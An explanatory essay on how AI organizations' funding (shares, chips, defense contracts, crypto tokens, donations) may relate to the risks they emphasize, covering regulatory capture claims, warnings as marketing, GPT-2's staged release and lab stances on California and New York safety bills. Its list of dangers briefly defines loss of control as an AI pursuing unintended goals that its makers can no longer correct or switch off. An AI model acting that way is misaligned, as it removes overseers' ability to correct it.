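# How financial stakes shape which AI risks an organization chooses to emphasize

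## What the money is and which dangers are at issue

Organizations that warn the public about artificial intelligence get their money from selling shares, selling chips or computing time, working for defense ministries, issuing crypto tokens, or collecting donations. They also disagree about what the main danger is. People on every side of the AI debate suspect that an organization's funding is connected to the danger it emphasizes, though they usually suspect this of other organizations and not their own.

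In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a donation-funded nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts other researchers' objections that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing. World Foundation, which raised $52 million in July 2026 by selling a crypto token called WLD, instead treats more powerful AI as a source of customers. It backs World ID, a system that scans people's irises to confirm that they are real and unique humans. World ID addresses the problem of bots and deepfakes eroding trust online, according to The Next Web's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale as proof-of-human demand accelerates*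 (2026). In a press release, World Foundation named the arrival of sophisticated AI systems and agents as one of two forces speeding up its business.

Both organizations have a financial stake, meaning money that an organization or person stands to gain or lose depending on what others believe about a danger. World's stake is obvious because fewer people would need an iris scan if they stopped worrying about bots. The institute's is less obvious, but its donors would presumably give less if they stopped believing in the danger. We can't tell from this whether either organization is wrong, or whether the money influenced its message.

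### Five ways of earning money

Equity is part-ownership of a company. Buyers of shares supply the money, and the share price rises when they expect larger future profits. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company received that money immediately, but its staff and early backers get money from their shares only when they sell them. Most of those shares are under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell before a set date.

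The fund manager Michael Kramer worked through those dates in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Employees past and present, together with directors and officers who are not founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Four further batches of 303 to 353 million come free between December 15 and February 2, and another 1.7 billion soon after the company reports its results for 2026. What investors believe about AI this winter therefore has a cash value for particular people on particular days. The sums are large. The shares opened at $111.50, which was 34% above the offering price by Euronews' count in *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and closed the next day at $88.30. Across 13.4 billion shares that is a fall of about $310 billion. Nothing suggests that news about a danger caused it. But such news can move a share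 price, and in either direction, since a model that frightens people may also sound like a model worth paying for. (Holders of equity in an unlisted company have to wait for a listing, a takeover or a private sale.)

Compute is the chips and data centers that companies use to train and run AI. Labs and other users pay whoever makes or owns the hardware. A chip maker receives payment around the time it delivers, while a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, receives monthly payments under contracts that can run for years. Both earn more when customers expect to need bigger models and to use them more, and less if a government restricts who may buy or how large a model anyone may train. For a lab, compute is an expense with nothing to cash out. The lab can still have a stake in what people believe about chips, because it benefits from a rule that keeps chips from its rivals.

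Governments pay for defense contracts with taxpayers' money, and legislators vote more of it for military AI when they think an enemy is catching up. A contractor bills as it delivers and then has to win the next contract, so future budgets matter to it as much as this year's. Its shareholders, if it has any, can cash out sooner, because the share price may jump when an award is announced.

Tokens are tradable units that a crypto project issues, and their price rises with demand for the project. Buyers may be users, speculators or investment funds. When WLD launched, Fortune (2023) reported that 75% of the tokens would go to the project's community, 13.5% to investors, 9.8% to the initial development team and 1.7% to a reserve. The total supply is 10 billion, so the team's share is 980 million tokens. That share was worth about $2.7 billion at the launch-day price of $2.76. BeInCrypto (2026)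 reported that buyers in a private sale in early 2026 paid about $0.27 per token, which would make the share worth about $265 million. WLD also has lock-ups, under which team and investor tokens become sellable a little each day and buyers in the July 2026 sale have to hold theirs for 12 months.

A token can also give the customer a financial stake in the seller's success. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, noted that some of the first financial firms due to try World ID on Zoom calls, or their crypto arms, had bought the WLD token. Such a firm may well fear deepfakes of its own executives, but it also gains if other firms come to fear deepfakes.

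Donations come from foundations, wealthy individuals, companies and the general public. Donors give more when they believe that the danger is real and that the recipient can do something about it. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so its staff's financial stake is their salaries, which depend on grants being renewed. These amounts are small next to equity, but the pressure is not necessarily small, because one donor can supply most of a small group's budget.

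Most people in this field have more than one role. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI and also co-founded World, and a donor to a safety charity may own shares in an AI lab.

### Seven dangers to choose among

An organization that wants to warn people about AI has at least these to pick from:

- Loss of control: an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.
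- Misuse for weapons or cyberattack: somebody uses an obedient system to design a pathogen, say, or to break into a power grid. Catastrophic risk is the usual name for this danger and loss of control together, where the outcome could be mass death or human extinction.
- A foreign rival getting ahead, which in American debate nearly always means China.
- Present harms, meaning damage that people have already documented: discrimination by automated decisions, fraud, loss of privacy, copyright infringement.
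- Bots and impersonation: fake people crowd out real ones online, or a fake voice or face passes for someone you know.
- Job loss.
- Concentration of power: whoever controls the best systems, whether a few companies or a government, gains a hold over everyone else.

These dangers overlap. When a criminal clones a manager's voice to steal money, the crime is both a present harm and a case of impersonation, and a researcher counting statements has to decide where to put it. More important for financial stakes, the dangers call for different and sometimes opposite policies, each of which makes some businesses richer and others poorer. Fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down, while fear of China is a reason to speed up. Someone worried about misuse will want to keep powerful models closed, but someone worried about concentrated power may want everyone to have a copy.

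Press coverage often reduces the disagreement over AI risk to two camps, one worried about present harms and the other about extinction. Bristow and colleagues call this a caricature, pointing to investors, open-source developers, security professionals and the crypto world, who fit neither camp. They do find one fundamental difference in how likely people think it is that AI will escape control. People who disagree about that will disagree about which risks deserve attention, even without a financial incentive.

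### Emphasis, conflicts of interest and capture

An organization's emphasis on a danger is the share of its public statements about AI danger that concern that particular one. If a charity publishes twenty warnings and fifteen concern loss of control, its emphasis on that danger is three quarters. A general phrase doesn't count toward any danger's share. For example, Anthropic describes itself to investors as a company devoted to securing AI's benefits and "mitigating its risks", which could mean any of the seven dangers. Emphasis doesn't measure how much an organization talks about danger, so a company that has issued only two warnings can have the same emphasis as one that issues them weekly.

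A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as income, could bias a judgment that others rely on. The definition comes from a US Institute of Medicine committee, which developed it for medicine in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009). According to the committee, the conflict exists whether or not the interest sways anyone. A lab employee who holds shares they cannot yet sell and advises a senator on the danger of that lab's models has a conflict of interest even if the advice is sound. The committee defined it this way because outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and trying to do so would be intrusive. It also said that money does not necessarily corrupt more than ambition or friendship does, but is easier to measure and regulate.

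The idea fits some AI organizations better than others. People don't expect a chip maker's advertisements to put the public first, but it becomes a problem when a legislature or newspaper treats the company as an expert on which dangers are real.

Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns public rules toward the industry's interest and away from the public's. An example would be a law that exempts the riskiest models from testing because their makers lobbied for the exemption. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, do not count a bad law as capture if industry had no hand in it, or lobbying as capture if it leads to a good law. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers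 discuss, as an important channel of industry influence, making it the most common answer. Through agenda-setting, the risks a company emphasizes can influence policy. Most interviewees did not think US policy was captured at the time. The interviews show what informed people believed about industry, which is weaker evidence than a record of what companies did. Wei and colleagues add that some companies' accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's own interests.

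If funding and emphasis do go together, the reason could be influence or selection. Influence means that money changes what people say, as when a researcher drops a paper on job loss for fear of losing a company's grant. Selection means that money goes to people who already emphasized the risks the funder cares about, as when a foundation worried about loss of control hires someone who has written only about that risk for ten years. A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues an example of selection, saying that industry can back people whose sincere commitments happen to match its own, without changing anyone's mind.

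Selection involves no wrongdoing by the individual researcher, but it can still skew public debate. Suppose five researchers stress one danger and five stress another, and all publish at the same rate. A funder then gives the first five enough money to double their output. The public now hears about their danger two thirds of the time instead of half, although no one has changed an opinion or told a lie. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) discuss this as "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. The best way to distinguish selection from influence is to look at what people said before they were funded.

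### How true statements can mislead

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Meta, which published research finding that features of Facebook help people grieve, live longer, feel better and turn out to vote. They say each finding may well be right, but that together the findings leave out the harms. A related technique, which they call "industrial distraction", draws attention to a different cause of the same harm, as when tobacco companies promoted sound research on asbestos and lung cancer. They argue from chosen cases and don't measure how common these practices are.

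Chance makes selective publicity easier. Suppose a safeguard works 60% of the time, and researchers test it in many small studies of ten trials each. About one study in six will find, by chance, that it worked less than half the time. Anyone who wants to discredit the safeguard can collect and circulate those studies, even if all of them were done honestly. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents formal models of this kind of sharing. In them, an industry can lead policymakers to beliefs that favor it without producing any favorable results itself, at least when the evidence is noisy enough for some studies to come out wrong.

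That mechanism needs repeated studies, so it applies better to present harms than to human extinction, which has no trials to select from. For more speculative dangers, the selection is among arguments, examples and airtime. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the heavy attention to text and image generation lets police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. Listeners have limited time, and they tend to judge a danger's size by how much people talk about it.

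Lopsided emphasis is not in itself evidence of bias. A cancer charity can focus on cancer without believing that heart disease is harmless. With AI, it is hard to know what balanced emphasis would look like, because experts disagree so widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. But one can still compare organizations with different incomes, compare what one organization tells different audiences, and look for statements that lose the speaker money, position or allies, since these are harder to attribute to self-interest.

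There are four competing views of how money affects which AI risks an organization emphasizes. The first is that warning of catastrophe is profitable, because it makes the product sound powerful and invites rules that suit large companies. The second is that organizations mostly profit from playing danger down, since alarm leads to regulation and lost sales. The third is that each organization stresses whichever danger its own product addresses. The fourth is that belief came first, and people founded, joined or funded organizations that shared the views they already held about AI.

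## The view that warnings of catastrophe pay

The heads of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have repeatedly told the public that their product might kill everyone, yet they continue to build it. Companies rarely say this about their products, and some critics think the lab heads do so for financial reasons. These critics, who agree about little else, include a European campaigner against harmful automated decisions and a former White House adviser who wants less regulation.

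Their case rests on three independent claims. The first is that a warning advertises the product, because anything that could end civilization must be powerful. The second is that it invites rules that large firms can bear but small rivals cannot. The third is that it draws attention away from harm AI is already causing. These claims describe how a warning helps a company, but they don't establish why the company issued it.

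### Danger as advertising

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risk may be real but argues that such warnings help sell the product anyway, "intentional or not". Labs need enormous amounts of capital, Serazio argues, so they have to persuade investors that they are building something extraordinary, and no technology sounds more powerful than one that could cause extinction. The warnings also appeal to customers, because an AI that could wipe out civilization can presumably handle everyday tasks like answering email. When Serazio wrote this, both OpenAI and Anthropic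 were aiming for a trillion-dollar stock market listing.

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes the same point about investors. He adds that alarming talk is an easy way to get attention, and that it lets a company pose as the savior whose AI, unlike everyone else's, will be safe. Bristow and colleagues say warnings can also help with recruitment, because they make the work sound important and prestigious. They add that news outlets earn more from dramatic stories, so a lab that warns of doom can expect free publicity.

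*The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes the writer Brian Phillips, who regards "too dangerous to release" as a move the industry has made before. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI said it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, and released a much smaller one instead.

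AI researchers usually shared their models, and many resented OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except media hype. Packt Hub collected complaints from Twitter, including one from Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, who accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI. He said that the work was good, that withholding the model inflated its reputation while nobody could replicate it, and that OpenAI got to talk about saving the world.

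OpenAI changed course within months. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full one. The first version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or 8% of the full model's 1,558 million. Next came a version about a quarter of full size, then one with 774 million. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the company planned to release the full model within a few months unless partners' findings or actual misuse gave it a reason not to. It released the full model that November.

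It is hard to say whether the warning paid. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell that February, and the warning annoyed academics whose good opinion a research group would normally want. But *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial* (Molina Avila, 2025) recounts that OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft within the same year. A reputation for having built something alarmingly good may well have helped, though nothing in this history shows that it brought in any of the money.

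In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues try to test four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused the rise. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and the resulting rush to build AI made people worry about extinction. Like the critics, Uuk has a stake in the debate, as an employee of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling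 for a pause.

This answer is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that a particular lab raised money on better terms because its chief executive sounded frightened. Measuring that effect would be difficult because labs tend to announce a danger and a new ability together. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reported the accusation from the head of OpenAI, which had earlier withheld GPT-2. But anyone who heard that Mythos was dangerous also heard that it was very good at hacking, and that skill alone could attract buyers.

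Warnings can also put people off AI. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was feeding the public's dislike of AI. Amodei replied that he did not think warnings were the main cause. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that this dislike has contributed to opposition to new data centers around the United States. If Baker is right, warnings that appeal to a company's shareholders may also make it harder for that company to get building permits.

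### Rules that rivals cannot afford

The claim about regulation is older. Yandle set out the general theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 he had joined a government council to review proposed regulations, and found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally even feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

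Yandle's example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it removes their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often when they address a widespread public concern, since a rule can then protect an industry from competition while citizens believe it serves only them. The theory does not imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol or that the two groups speak to each other.

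In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups, applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He used the national prohibition of the 1920s as his example instead of Sunday closing. He describes the Baptists of AI as true believers and the bootleggers as chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a cartel of AI vendors and protected it from startups and from open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis and which, he says, left the biggest banks bigger than before.

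A month later, Andreessen described the barrier in more detail on his firm's podcast, saying that an AI company would need fleets of lawyers and policy staff to work through the compliance checklists. For *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’ that want to regulate*, Confino (2023) asked which big companies he meant, but a spokesperson declined to give examples.

Andreessen also stretches the theory. Yandle's bootleggers gain from the rule itself, but Andreessen calls anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster panic about AI "probably a Bootlegger", and he has universities, think tanks and activist groups in mind. A university researcher would gain nothing from a cartel but might gain from alarm, whether or not a law followed. By that standard, somebody whose salary depends on opposing AI regulation deserves the same suspicion. Andreessen concedes that questioning people's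 motives is not enough, and that one has to consider both groups' arguments on their merits.

The most prominent version of the charge is aimed at Anthropic. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI czar, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

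Anthropic's chief executive responded a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that the company had supported. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

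To see how far this answers Sacks, suppose that a much heavier rule costs every company it covers $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so it would pay 0.03% of its revenue. A startup with $100 million in revenue would pay 20%, but an exemption like California's would spare it. A company that had just grown to $600 million would pay 3.3%, about a hundred times Anthropic's share. The exemption therefore protects small startups well but doesn't help a company that has grown large enough to become a rival.

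Amodei's later proposals raise the same difficulty. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 he called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. These proposals would plausibly help Anthropic, because a capable open model could take its customers and distillation can copy some of what it sells. But someone who feared powerful AI and owned no shares would also want to test the most capable models first and would worry about who could copy them, so we can't tell from the proposals alone which reason is behind them.

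The benefit may also be smaller than Sacks thinks. Amodei argues that AI concentrates economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. If few companies can afford the chips, the cost of compliance will exclude few others. Kahn similarly argues that big restaurant chains cope with regulation more easily than small owners, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The car industry is somewhat concentrated, but Kahn doesn't think regulation is the main reason.

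### Attention drawn away from present harms

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) says he thinks AI companies have found a new way to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making in Europe. He contrasts tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, with AI executives, who talk about harms that have not happened yet. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of information. Then Elon Musk and other executives signed the letter calling for a pause. None of them paused, according to Kayser-Bril, who suspects that the letter had another purpose.

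In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, as did many academics, politicians and philanthropists. The statement proposed no law and committed its signers to no action. It also did not mention discrimination, fraud or copyright, though a single sentence could not have covered many risks.

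Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement's wording that September. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. He contrasts her warning with a US government document from 2016 and a Commission document from 2021, neither of which lists the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The sequence suggests a connection, but Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that the statement changed her mind about the act, and she could have had other reasons to want lighter rules for business.

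His account is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge. Sacks thinks Anthropic spreads fear to get strict regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies spread fear to escape it. They could both be right if the labs want rules for future models but none for the products they sell now. Bristow and colleagues describe how a company can appear to call for regulation in this way while avoiding any that would affect technologies too ordinary to threaten human existence. A lab that asked for strict rules on both extinction risk and copyright would fit neither account.

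Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the diversion has happened. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and the displacement of workers. Swoboda and colleagues also think that frightening people would be a risky strategy for a company trying to avoid regulation, because a frightened public may demand more of it. They accept that there could be some trade-offs, such as whether to spend effort removing bias from training data. Their examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but not how much more those politicians would have done without that talk.

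Experiments can compare the two situations directly, at least for members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

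Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. Even if no effect were real, three or four of these tests would pass the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 by luck, so they also calculated p-values that correct for the number of tests. The table gives the change that extinction headlines caused, with the corrected p-value in brackets.

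| What participants rated | First study to ask | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

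The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger study. Every group in the June study also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a person who reads about extinction stops caring about discrimination. The experiments are less helpful for testing Kayser-Bril's version, which concerns politicians and journalists. Survey respondents can give every danger a high score, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and a newspaper has limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on institutions' agendas,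 funding and regulatory attention as an open question. Molina Avila concluded from a close reading of OpenAI's public texts that the company's stress on future threats may divert attention from present harms. Such a reading can show what OpenAI emphasizes, but not what regulators then neglect.

### Benefit and motive

Proof that warnings of catastrophe enrich AI companies would show a conflict of interest, but not that anyone warned for the money. Ng is more careful about this than most people who make the accusation. He writes that any specific person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. He also describes how rewards could shape a message without anyone lying. Somebody makes a mild statement about danger, receives attention or praise, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, that person feels obliged to stay consistent with their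 earlier statements. The rewards would have influenced the message, but the speaker might still pass Andreessen's polygraph test at every stage.

Selection could produce the same result with even less calculation. If investors prefer founders who describe AI as terrifyingly powerful, founders who sincerely see it that way will raise more money and build larger companies, and the public will hear more from them.

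Jack Clark's career shows how hard it is to tell sincere concern from financial motive. In 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, Anandkumar addressed her complaint about GPT-2 to him. Six years later, Sacks was responding to Clark when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. That Clark faced the same accusation at two employers suggests a lasting concern rather than one company's messaging. But he had a financial stake in AI at both, so money could also explain the consistency. Anything Clark wrote about AI earlier, as a technology journalist, would be better evidence.

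## The view that money rewards playing danger down

If warning of extinction were good for business, one would expect most companies that profit from AI to do it, and most don't. A company that admits its product is dangerous gives legislators a reason to regulate it and customers a reason to hesitate. Someone who later sues can also quote the warning as proof that the company knew. Tobacco companies had the same reasons to dispute the evidence on smoking. On this view, a lab head who talks about extinction is taking a commercial risk and probably has some motive other than profit.

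### What executives said up to 2024

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this argument in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and all nine had outperformed the S&P 500 since ChatGPT came out. Yet when Lovely collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction, Lovely found only one serving head of a Big Tech company, Elon Musk, who had said outright that AI threatens human existence.

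The other executives mostly dismissed the danger or didn't mention it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said only that nothing anyone was working on for the next year came close to that kind of risk. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, praised generative AI in a 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

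A journalist chose these quotations, and in some of the others in the collection, executives acknowledge the danger. Lovely also quotes Nadella saying in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem", and Google's Sundar Pichai naming loss of control as the downside of AI. An executive who sees no danger would also say so without a financial incentive.

One episode does suggest a commercial motive. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meal at his home and tried to talk him out of publicly warning about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. But he also brought researchers, who argued that neural networks were a long way from superintelligence. He may have both disbelieved the warnings and feared their consequences.

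Lovely's other evidence is that the two best-known lab heads toned down their warnings. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he said the worst case was "Lights out for all of us." When senators asked him a similar question under oath that May, he did not mention extinction, although he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk the same month. In November he said "we're heading towards the best world ever", and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he named was change in the labor market.

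Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25% in October 2023. When an interviewer asked for his figure again in November 2024, he declined to give one. He said that companies should measure risks as they come up and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

Lovely thinks that investors, lawyers and above all the threat of regulation changed how both men spoke as their companies grew, but allows that they may have just changed their minds. By then the labs also had less need for frightening talk, because they were attracting money and engineers without it. If so, warnings could help a lab while it is small and hurt it once it is large. This is hard to test on two people whose companies grew every year, because growth will seem related to anything else that changed over the same period.

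### Altman and Amodei since then

Lovely's quotations end in December 2024, and Altman's and Amodei's positions have diverged since then. In September 2025 Amodei told KQED that a California safety bill he supported dealt with "what we call catastrophic risks". The following February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and named two dangers, misuse and AI systems acting outside their users' control. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that requiring companies to be transparent was no longer enough. Although Amodei had called slowing down the last thing anyone wanted twenty months earlier, the company now said governments should have a way to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

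Growth can't explain both changes, because Anthropic was far larger in 2026 than when Amodei softened his tone. The company's explanation is that its models became more dangerous, and it cites the thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that Mythos found. Another possibility is that warnings had become less damaging to the company, since it loses less by admitting danger to people who already believe in it. By 2026 the public was hostile to AI. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November.

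Labs did continue to soften their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached set danger thresholds. That same month, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block models. A pause would immediately reduce a lab's sales, while a request for legislation has little financial effect unless the legislation passes.

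Altman's public tone about AI's dangers has stayed mild in the few recent examples available. He accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, and Aronoff (2026) criticizes him in *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* for thinking society should "accept some bad things" about AI. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) supports "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" but doesn't name any danger the tests should look for.

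### Three state bills

Lobbying is a useful check on what companies say in speeches because a company that lobbies on a bill has to say what it wants. Three American bills on catastrophic risk have forced the labs to take a position or visibly avoid one.

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety protocols, and would have tied their liability for damage to the quality of those protocols. The trade group NetChoice argued against the bill by denying the danger. Its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called mass-casualty attacks with AI-assisted weapons "theoretical" and the damage the bill would do to California's economy "all too real". OpenAI also opposed the bill, saying it could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Meta, Microsoft and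 Google sent lawmakers long letters, and Local News Matters (2024) noted that opponents focused on the cost of compliance for startups.

Anthropic first asked for changes and got some of them. It then warned in a letter to Governor Newsom that serious misuse of AI could occur within one to three years, and judged that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, The Decoder reported. But the company declined to explicitly support or oppose the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok chatbot, backed it and described the decision as a "tough call". Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also backed it, in a statement that Axios published in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Those still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employer and backing a bill that might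 have lowered the value of their own shares. Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 53 followed in 2025. Before the final vote, amendments removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Anthropic was the only frontier lab to register support. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters or opponents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act the same year, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments with the bill's sponsors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

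The table combines these records with the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The institute registered support for SB 53, so it is not neutral here.

| Company | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law, 2025) | RAISE Act (law, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position, but urged California to align with federal and global rules | Supported at signing |
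| Anthropic | Called it a net benefit after amendments, without formal support | Supported | Supported at signing |
| Google | Opposed | TechNet, a trade group that represents it, opposed the bill unless amended | A trade group with ties to it opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through trade groups |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No public position | No public position |

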